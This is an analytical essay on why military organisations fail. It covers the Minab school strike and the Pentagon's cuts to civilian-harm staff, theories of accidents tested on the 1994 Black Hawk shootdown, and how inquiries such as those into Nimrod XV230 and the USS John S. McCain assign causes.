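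After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and checks for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project of its own. Some targeting experts want automated comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps. Such a comparison might well have flagged the school in Minab, because public maps do not take their labels from MIDB. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

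### The team that did not look

Centcom once had staff whose job was to find out where civilians were. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, whom the military had misidentified, and nine of his relatives. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a plan to reduce such deaths, and the Pentagon released it in August 2022 as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan.

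According to ProPublica, about 200 people eventually worked on the programme, around 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon and others on the staffs of regional commands. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked, and to check and update the no-strike list. If a strike went wrong, they were supposed to help establish why.

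Critics of the civilian protection programme argued that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that another layer of oversight could slow commanders too much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth regarded the programme as "woke", according to Rose and Allam (2026), *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Soon after taking office in 2025, he asked the top commanders to choose among a 65% staff cut, a small central office in Washington, and abolition. Nine chose the staff cut, which preserved the most of the programme, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep all of it.

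Centcom's leaders argued for keeping their whole team. Rose and Allam quote a memo warning that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The memo dates from about a year before the strike, which makes it better evidence than what officials recalled afterwards.

Hegseth made the cuts anyway. Bloomberg's sources said he removed about 90% of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from 10 people to one. Rose and Allam put its original size at 16, and ProPublica reported in March that Centcom had refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

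No one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to the officials involved in the investigation. They blamed a lack of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not required but had become routine.

Nobody can say with confidence that a review would have saved the school. The programme's staff were at work in 2023 and 2024, yet the 2019 note remained in its separate tool and the record stayed wrong. But former staff say that detailed mapping would have begun only when the Pentagon ordered plans for a campaign. They would then have started with the town and looked for its schools, whereas a targeting officer starts with a military site and considers whether to hit it. That makes their review more likely to have caught the mistake than having another person check the target file.

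Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, relaying an investigation by The Intercept, reports that service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. This could be useful if the software draws on public maps and recent pictures, but if it relies on the same records as the target list, the assessment will contain the same mistakes.

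### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the programme on 13 May. The evaluation is the strongest evidence about the cuts because its findings are official and on the record.

The 2022 plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but it had fully completed none of them by the deadline.

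Some of the trouble began under the previous administration. The programme that Hegseth cut was unfinished and had not been especially well run. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. The senior committee in charge met seven times in two years, did not assign lead offices for each action until December 2024, and did not adequately track progress.

In February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to it. As of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on either proposal, but the department acted as if he had. Officials stopped paying for a database on civilian harm that was due to open that October, the committee stopped meeting, and many staff left or moved to other work. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

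The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm remained in force after most of the people who were supposed to carry it out had gone. This gap between rules and practice came from the top of the organisation and opened much faster than the one at Minot, where crews let their practice drift away from the written rules.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate the Center. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with that policy and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy disagreed that a plan was necessary, so the recommendation remains unresolved.

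Whether the Pentagon broke the law is disputed. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders two days later that they were violating it, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested some of the disruption came from reorganisation. His defence is hard to reconcile with the department's May 2025 proposal to Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. A former head of harm assessments at the Center called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported.

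The lost database could also have helped the military corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. In testimony that same week, Cooper said the United States had no means of doing so.

By August the Pentagon was considering a partial revival of the programme, according to Rose and Allam.

### The UN mission's conclusion and its limits

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians in Minab. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that a strike in Lamerd, which killed 22 people on the same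 day as the Minab attack, was the same war crime.

"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's report does not bind any government, though prosecutors could use its evidence later. The United States has never joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

Just Security had reached a milder conclusion earlier in the year, when less was known. It argued that using years-old data on a fixed building, whose conversion was visible in commercial imagery, was hard to reconcile with the duty to take every feasible precaution. Breaching that duty violates the law of war but is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough.

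The disagreement depends largely on what people knew. If everyone honestly believed the building was a naval facility and had no particular reason to doubt it, Just Security's view is the stronger one. According to Kayhan's account of its report, the mission thought the United States had been reckless, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. The alerts that CNN's sources described would support the mission's view if commanders knew about them, but a general warning that much of the data was old would be weaker evidence than a warning about Minab.

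### The report Congress has not seen

Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to investigate the strike, which should have given the inquiry some independence. Bloomberg reported in June that the general had submitted a report in April, which then went to Centcom for review. The command whose targeting was under investigation has therefore controlled the findings for months, though Cooper told members of Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

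Lawmakers have tried to get answers. On 24 July Senator Kaine's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth asking about the target lists and citing the analyst's 2019 concerns. The same month Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine colleagues told Hegseth in a letter that the cuts to the civilian-harm programme might have broken federal law. More than 70 Democrats sent him further questions on 8 October, and a week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful" and demanded the report's release.

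By then, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times. Officially, the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

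As of mid-October, Congress had drafted but not enacted provisions on disclosing the Minab report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but would not require its release to the public. The Pentagon could also put off the deadline for as long as it described the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft would seek to compel the release of the Minab report and of other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final text.

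## Why such failures happen: rival explanations tested on one accident

The organisations behind the Minot flight, the Gettysburg's missiles and the Minab strike all had written rules, several layers of checking and many competent people. Sociologists and engineers have argued for more than forty years about why such organisations still fail. Some think accidents are unavoidable in certain kinds of system, while others think a good organisation can prevent them. Several of these writers have analysed the same accident, so their explanations can be compared on one set of facts.

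### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New in Modern Air Warfare*, no friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft has killed more people since the Cold War. The helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone in the north, and controllers tracked air traffic from an AWACS, a large radar aircraft.

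Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct the accident. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the border, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone. Their identification equipment kept sending the code for flights over Turkey because the crews did not know that the zone had its own code.

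After a stop at Zakhu, the helicopter crews reported that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The controller did not know which town "Lima" meant and did not look it up. Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals, and their symbol disappeared from the AWACS screens.

The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters had. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar showed a low, slow contact. He queried its code and got no friendly reply. He tried another identification mode, which showed a friendly reply for about a second and then none for the next four or five. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, the controllers answered that they had nothing on radar there. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not say it might be friendly.

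Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, Russian-made helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and none of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training had shown these tanks. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", but later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

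GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, found that the pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop them. Officials from the operation told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry. One official familiar with the inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes. Some of those mistakes will support almost any theory, so it is more useful to look for facts that a theory explains poorly.

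### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads fast, leaving people little time to stop it. A system with both will eventually have what he called a "normal accident", normal because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is very rare.

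Perrow also argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Michigan reactor whose core partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant. Another example is NORAD's test messages, which a faulty chip turned into a false alarm in June 1980.

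The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's idea to the history of US nuclear forces. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the forces' problems reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetent organisations. He also thought the forces had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

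Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to avoid disaster, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called **high-reliability organisations**. According to Dulac and colleagues' summary of this research, leaders in such organisations treat safety and performance as joint priorities. Staff learn from near misses and simulations as well as from accidents. The chain of command is clear, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. These organisations also duplicate important jobs. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft.

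Perrow's idea of complexity fits the Black Hawk case well, because the danger came from combining two decisions that were each reasonable alone: the exemption for flights to Zakhu and the choice of radio frequency. The operation's commander had heard the frequency choice described as a safety measure because the Army's radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment.

Tight coupling fits the accident much less well. The F-15s were far faster and better armed than the helicopters, and could have waited while the AWACS crew checked. The accident was also foreseeable. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radars onto them too often. They had argued that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

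The high-reliability school has a different problem, which is how it identifies reliable organisations. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that nearly any dangerous activity that is still allowed to operate would pass this test. Provide Comfort probably would have passed, since it had flown over 50,000 hours in more than 1,000 days without a major accident. But by the 3/N rule described earlier, 1,000 safe days are consistent with about one accident a year.

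The operation's practices were weaker than its clean record suggested. The AWACS crew had completed only one of the two simulator sessions it needed before deploying, and some members missed that one. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Air Force secretary's assurance in 1993 that for such missions "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". A supporter of the high-reliability school could fairly say that the operation lacked the training and culture the theory requires, but nobody made this diagnosis before the accident.

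### How practice moves away from the rules

Neither theory deals much with how failures develop over time, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Engineers had recorded leaks past these seals since the start of the programme, according to *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* in The New Atlantis. Vaughan argued that each safe return made the leaks seem more acceptable, until people treated a warning sign as an ordinary part of flying. She called this the **normalisation of deviance**.

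Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, offered a related explanation for the Black Hawk shootdown. Scott Snook was an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, and had himself been a victim of friendly fire. He analysed the behaviour of individuals, groups and the whole organisation, and linked them through **practical drift**, the slow departure of working practice from written procedure. The process runs roughly as follows:

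1. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit has to coordinate closely.
2. In quiet periods the units rarely depend on one another, and each adapts the rules to its own work.
3. The adaptations save time and cause no harm, so newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job.
4. One day the units do depend on one another, and each assumes that the others are following the written rules.

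On the AWACS, for example, the controller for aircraft on their way to the zone was supposed to hand the helicopters over to the controller for the zone. Crews had stopped doing this, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers for a short visit seemed wasteful. On 14 April the helicopters flew much deeper into the zone, and the zone controller did not know they were there.

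In Vaughan's account of NASA, the people making the decisions could see the evidence of damage and had learned to accept it. In Snook's practical drift, by contrast, each group sees only its own harmless shortcut, and nobody sees how the shortcuts combine. Minot looks more like practical drift, since the schedulers and the crews had each relaxed a different part of the process.

Drift does not explain everything in the Iraq shootdown. The exemption for the helicopters was official, and the incompatible radios resulted from how the two services had bought equipment. The lead pilot's failure to report the contact is harder to classify. A representative of the accident board told GAO that such reports may not have been common practice, which sounds like drift. But about a week before the shootdown, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, a senior officer reminded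 pilots that they had to report. The gap between rule and practice was therefore already known, and the reminder had not closed it.

### Leveson's missing controls

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from what must never happen, in this case firing at a friendly aircraft, and asks who was supposed to prevent it. An analyst using her method lists everyone with some control over that outcome, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At each level, the analyst asks what instructions people gave, what they believed about the situation, and what feedback could have corrected them. In her view, an accident can occur even if every part works as intended, because safety depends on how the parts interact.

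This method is particularly good at explaining the mistakes of senior officers. The commander of Provide Comfort believed that helicopter and fighter operations were properly coordinated. He had flown as a passenger in the Black Hawks and thought the AWACS was following them well. He also flew F-16s, and saw helicopter schedules at his squadron's briefings. But the squadron's leader had made a special effort to get those schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low, and the F-15 pilots never received them. The commander's own observations had misled him, and there was no formal audit to correct his mistake.

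When the operation changed in 1991, its leaders also abolished the post responsible for coordinating the Army's centre at Zakhu with the Air Force staff. They did not update the operations plan or find another way to do the work.

Leveson and colleagues agree that practices had drifted, but they dispute part of Snook's account. He attributed the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which kept the two controllers from sitting next to each other as usual. They reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. The objection is strong, but had the two sat together, one might still have mentioned the helicopters to the other.

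The two accounts also lead to different remedies. If Snook is right that everyone behaved much as one would expect, stricter rules alone may restart the cycle, because rules written for the worst day will feel excessive on every other day. It would make more sense to keep procedures close to how the work is actually done and to train units together so they learn one another's real habits. Leveson would give more responsibility to people higher up, who should monitor whether practice has moved beyond safe limits and make sure that equipment and plans change together.

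Afterwards the military did some of both, retraining every AWACS crew and adding helicopter flight times to the daily orders. It also gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. The stripes are the measure most robust to drift, because they keep working when crews get careless.

A smaller technical question, why electronic identification failed, could matter as much as any of this. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017) argues that no inquiry or later study recognised the importance of the pilots' choice to rely mainly on Mode I, the identification mode for which the helicopters had the wrong code. According to GAO, some of the queries the pilots described should have produced a friendly reply whatever code the helicopters were using. The Air Force never established why they did not. If that reply had held for five seconds instead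 of one, the pilots would probably not have fired, despite the confusion above them.

*Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, by Ladkin and Stuphorn, uses another formal method, starting from the accident board's executive summary. Even a careful analysis that starts there can inherit the board's errors. GAO found that the board's president had been wrong about the identification codes, and that the board's report did not cover the pilots' duty to contact the officer on the AWACS.

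### When another check makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could reduce security, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** An added part can bring down the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** People take less care because they expect someone else to do the job.
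- **Overcompensation.** People feel safer and take more risks.

Some invented numbers show how the danger from insiders can grow. Suppose a plant has a 10% chance of an outside attack each year, each guard independently misses an attacker one time in five, and one guard in 1,000 is an insider who could defeat all the others.

| Guards | Successful outside attack | Insider | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
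| 1 | 2.00% | 0.10% | 2.10% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.40% | 0.42% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Three guards are safer than two, but a fourth adds more risk than he removes. If only one guard in 100,000 were an insider, the safest number would be six. So the argument shows that there is a limit, but no one can tell whether a plant has reached it without real figures.

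Bunn made a similar point in his reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He added other ways a larger guard force could backfire, and cited evidence from interviews that some American plants already had these problems. But he argued that none of this proved that more guards would not bring a substantial benefit.

The Black Hawk case offers some support for Sagan. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, notes that the second pilot should have confirmed the helicopters' identity independently, but each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly. An Air Force investigating officer instead thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the target. Either way, having a second pilot gave no real protection. The AWACS also carried experienced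 staff to supervise the new crew, but during the flight one of them took a break in the galley while another read a book and napped.

High-reliability research describes a way to prevent shirking. On the carriers, the Navy trained people to "own" a problem until they had solved it or someone able to solve it had taken over. Extra people can help if they all behave like this. Dulac and colleagues think it works on carriers because the tasks are fairly simple and there is room to delay or divert aircraft. They also point out that junior sailors can abort a landing but cannot order one to go ahead. This limit on their authority may be the more useful lesson for weapons. The wingman's ambiguous answer counted as permission to fire, whereas under a stricter rule anything short of a clear identification would have stopped the attack.

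*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not how often real guards behave that way. The experiments described earlier, in which pairs missed as many unreported faults as individuals did, are better evidence of how people behave.

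### What could prove the theories wrong

The theories give different advice about the three things armed forces most often do after an accident. Not every prediction below appears in the original works, but each follows fairly directly from its theory.

| Theory | Adding checks | Centralising authority | Punishing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Can add complexity and new failures | Helps with tight coupling, but complexity needs local judgement | Changes little, because the system stays the same |
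| High reliability | Helps if people take responsibility | Helps if juniors can still stop the work | Harms learning if people hide mistakes |
| Normalisation of deviance | Fails if the checkers accept the same risks | Helps only if leaders question those risks | Changes little, because the group's standards remain |
| Practical drift | Works at first, then weakens in quiet periods | Produces rules that units will adapt again | Changes little, because replacements would behave alike |
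| Leveson's control model | Helps if the check enforces a specific constraint | Helps if leaders get accurate feedback | Makes it harder to learn what happened |

Critics often complain that the first two theories can explain any outcome. Perrow's defenders can treat an accident in a complex system as confirmation of his theory, and say that a system without one may still have one. They can also decide that a safe system was never tightly coupled, which is roughly how Dulac and colleagues account for aircraft carriers. The high-reliability school can say that an organisation was reliable until its culture deteriorated. Snook even called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization", implying that both theories are partly right.

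The newer theories face the same objection, because after any accident an investigator can find a practice that differed from the manual or a control that somebody could have added. McCarthy's MIT thesis later applied Leveson's model to another friendly-fire accident and again found flaws in control. That finding may well be correct, but the method is designed to look for such flaws. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) used Snook's book to interpret the Gettysburg shootdown three days after it happened, and suggested that similar communication failures "likely played a role". The Navy's investigation later found communication failures, but the guess deserves little credit because it would fit almost any friendly-fire incident.

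The theories can be tested if researchers commit to predictions in advance. For example, they could rate systems for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, then check whether the ratings predict accidents. This would test whether Perrow's two properties raise the risk of an accident, but not his claim that one must eventually happen.

Drift should be easier to measure. After a training programme or a rule change, observers could repeatedly compare what crews do with what the manual says. If Snook is right, the gap should grow during quiet periods and shrink when units often have to work together. Armed forces could test extra checks by planting harmless errors and varying the number of people who look for them. They should also vary whether each person knows what the previous checker found, since the shirking Sagan describes depends on people expecting someone else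 to have looked.

Central control would need to be tested in realistic exercises with a time limit. Provide Comfort's rules already required pilots to involve the officer on the AWACS, but the pilots acted faster than anyone above them could respond. A useful exercise would record how often central control prevents a mistaken shot and how often it delays a necessary one.

Punishment is the hardest explanation to test, because when fewer mistakes are reported, people may be making fewer or may be more afraid to report them. But the Black Hawk case does show that the threat of punishment can hinder an investigation. The pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and their explanations changed significantly between the day of the shootdown and the official investigation a week later. The AWACS crew disagreed about who had been responsible for tracking unknown aircraft, and one of them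 was later court-martialled. Leveson and colleagues concluded that the threat of prosecution made it impossible to work out exactly what had gone wrong between them.

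## How inquiries find causes, and why they disagree

After the Black Hawk shootdown, the threat of prosecution affected what witnesses told investigators. Armed forces try to limit this problem by separating two kinds of inquiry. A **safety investigation** looks for causes to prevent another accident, and usually keeps testimony from being used for discipline. An **accountability investigation** can support discipline, prosecution or compensation, which gives witnesses a reason to say as little as possible.

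After a serious US military aircraft accident, a safety investigation and an accountability investigation often run at the same time. The safety board can promise a pilot that the service will use a statement only to prevent accidents, so the pilot may admit to skipping a check. The board gives the flight-recorder data and the wreckage to the accountability investigators, but withholds the confidential statement and its own analysis. The accountability investigators have to interview the pilot again, and the pilot may refuse to answer. The service can therefore know why an aircraft crashed but be unable to tell the families everything.

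### Who can ask, and who has to answer

The table describes US practice, except for the last row, which also covers Britain.

| Inquiry | Appointing authority | Power to compel evidence | Protection of testimony | Standard of proof | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | A commander, often in the same chain of command | Over service members and federal employees | Only the right against self-incrimination | More likely than not | The command decides, subject to freedom-of-information law |
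| Military safety board | A commander or the service's safety authorities | Over service members | Strong, if the board promises confidentiality | No legal threshold | Usually facts only |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Standing agency whose members the President appoints | Subpoenas | Little confidentiality, but courts cannot use its reports in damages suits | "Probable cause", with no fixed threshold | Full report and much of the evidence |
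| Court of inquiry | A senior commander | Subpoenas, including for civilians | Parties have lawyers, but their evidence can support charges | Usually more likely than not | Varies, and hearings can be public |
| Defense Department inspector general | The President, with Senate approval | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | Protects the identity of people who complain | More likely than not for misconduct, audit standards for evaluations | Most evaluations, fewer misconduct reports |
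| Government Accountability Office | Works for Congress under a head with a 15-year term | Right to agency records, but no general power over witnesses | No formal shield | "Sufficient, appropriate" evidence | Nearly all unclassified reports |
| Independent review | A minister or defense secretary | Usually none without a special statute | Depends on its terms | The reviewers choose | The minister or secretary usually decides |

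Courts of inquiry are now rare in the United States. The Navy held a public one in 2001, after the submarine Greeneville sank a Japanese training ship. Britain's former boards of inquiry were more like American command investigations, in which officers appoint other officers to find out what happened.

The US Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), known as AR 15-6, gives the commander who orders an investigation a great deal of influence over it. That commander writes the questions and chooses the investigating officer. The commander also usually decides whether to approve the findings, and may change or add to them if the evidence in the file supports it. Centcom had similar influence over an inquiry into its own work because it reviewed the unpublished Minab report.

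Commanders can order soldiers and federal employees to testify, but an AR 15-6 investigator can only ask contractors, retired officers and other civilians to do so. An AR 15-6 investigation into software like Maven would depend on the manufacturer's voluntary cooperation for part of its evidence.

The standard of proof can also remove a real cause from a report. AR 15-6 requires each finding to have more evidence for it than against it. Suppose that an investigator considers three possible failures, each with an independent 40% chance of having contributed to an accident. None of them passes the test alone, but the chance that at least one contributed is:

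1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

A careful investigator could report that the evidence does not establish any of the three, and a hurried reader could take this to mean that nothing went wrong. AR 15-6 allows such negative findings, so it helps if the investigator also lists the possibilities that remain open.

Inspectors general and GAO are more independent of the commander, but they have limits too. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry by the Defense Department's inspector general to protect matters such as operational plans, although he must tell Congress. Each service also has its own inspector general, who reports to that service's leaders. The US Army's *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025) bars Army inspectors general from referring a complaint for investigation until they have found some credible evidence for it. GAO has a strong right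 to see records, but its findings tend to come late. It corrected the Air Force's account of the Black Hawks' identification codes three years after the shootdown.

### Nimrod XV230: the fire and the safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan about 90 seconds after it finished refuelling from a tanker aircraft. All 14 people aboard died.

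The RAF appointed a Board of Inquiry. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary XV230*, a wing commander led it with support from two squadron leaders from the Nimrod force's own headquarters. The crash site was too dangerous to visit, so they worked from the accident data recorder, part of a damaged mission tape, interviews, and evidence that the first troops on the scene had collected.

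The Board thought that fuel had escaped from either a pressure-release device on the main tank or a leaking coupling. The fuel then probably reached a hot-air pipe through a gap in the insulation and ignited near where the wing joins the fuselage. The Board could not be certain of this, according to a ministry press release carried by WiredGov (2007).

This was a good explanation of how the aircraft caught fire. But the RAF also confirmed to FlightGlobal that earlier flight testing had identified the risk, which left open why nobody had dealt with it. In December 2007 the defence secretary, Des Browne, appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to conduct a wider review. His terms of reference went back to 1979, when this version of the Nimrod entered service, and included assessing where responsibility lay.

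According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave largely agreed with the Board about where the fire started and what lit it, though he had new evidence about the source of the fuel. In a later speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), he called the loss a technical failure with deeper causes in organisation and management.

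Most of his criticism concerned the aircraft's **safety case**, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the ministry, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case should have listed everything that could cause a disaster, including fuel near a hot pipe, and shown how the ministry controlled each danger. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". In the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

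He also blamed cost pressure. He thought the ministry's repeated cuts and reorganisations between 1998 and 2006 had distracted senior people from keeping aircraft fit to fly. A board of three officers investigating one fire would have struggled to reach this conclusion, because the evidence lay in years of budgets and management decisions, many of them made by people far senior to the board.

*The Nimrod Review* criticised ten people by name, from the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave tested whether their conduct had fallen short of what one could reasonably expect "at the time, given their rank, roles and responsibilities" (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*). He also required that naming them be fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

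He did all this without the power to compel anyone to give evidence, because the review was not a statutory public inquiry. It sat in ministry buildings and borrowed some ministry staff. Pennington, a scientist who had chaired a public inquiry himself, nevertheless thought in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review's conclusions left no doubt about its independence. The government published the full text in October 2009, which made it harder for the ministry to ignore the awkward parts.

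Ireton, a legal scholar, argues that ministers should decide an inquiry's main purpose before choosing its form. That purpose may be to guide policy, to examine particular events in detail, or to correct the historical record. In the Nimrod case, the Board examined the event and Haddon-Cave dealt mainly with policy and responsibility, so the two reports are less contradictory than they appear from their headline findings.

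His central claim was that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, because the RAF stopped using the hot-air system in flight after the accident, which suggests that a simple precaution was available. His dates are more open to dispute. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a campaigners' website, argues that he placed the failures in the wrong period. The source is weak, but the point matters because a decline that began before 1998 would implicate different senior officers.

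### USS John S. McCain: the crew or the Navy

Shortly before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles at the next console. The crew accidentally transferred steering to that console as well. The helmsman found his wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. When the crew tried to slow down, they at first reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts, which helped swing the ship into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died in the collision.

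In report text reproduced in SAFETY4SEA's *US Navy lack of compliance lead to warships collisions*, the Navy attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". The captain had rejected advice from three of his officers to bring in the full watch team for crowded waters sooner. The Navy also found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering emergency, and it treated the crew's poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor.

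The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, ranked the causes differently. Its *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The contributing factors include the crew's confusion, their failure to follow emergency procedures, and the steering system's backup manual mode, which allowed one console to take control without any action at the other. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reported that the NTSB also criticised the Navy for failing to limit the crew's fatigue.

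The Navy's and the NTSB's accounts agree on most of the facts. Both include an untrained crew and a mistake at the console, but the Navy put the crew's conduct first, while the NTSB put first the failures of those responsible for training them. Because the Navy holds captains responsible for everything on board, it can easily end an inquiry at the captain. A commentary on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog accepted that "Command is Command" but pointed out that the NTSB's probable cause began well beyond the ship. The NTSB has its own bias, since it exists to make recommendations and can recommend more when the cause is the Navy's training system than when it is a captain's bad decision.

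The NTSB's ranking seems more useful for preventing another collision, because a new captain would have inherited the same console and training system. The Navy's ranking is more useful for deciding whether this captain should have been in command, because he had received sound advice and rejected it.

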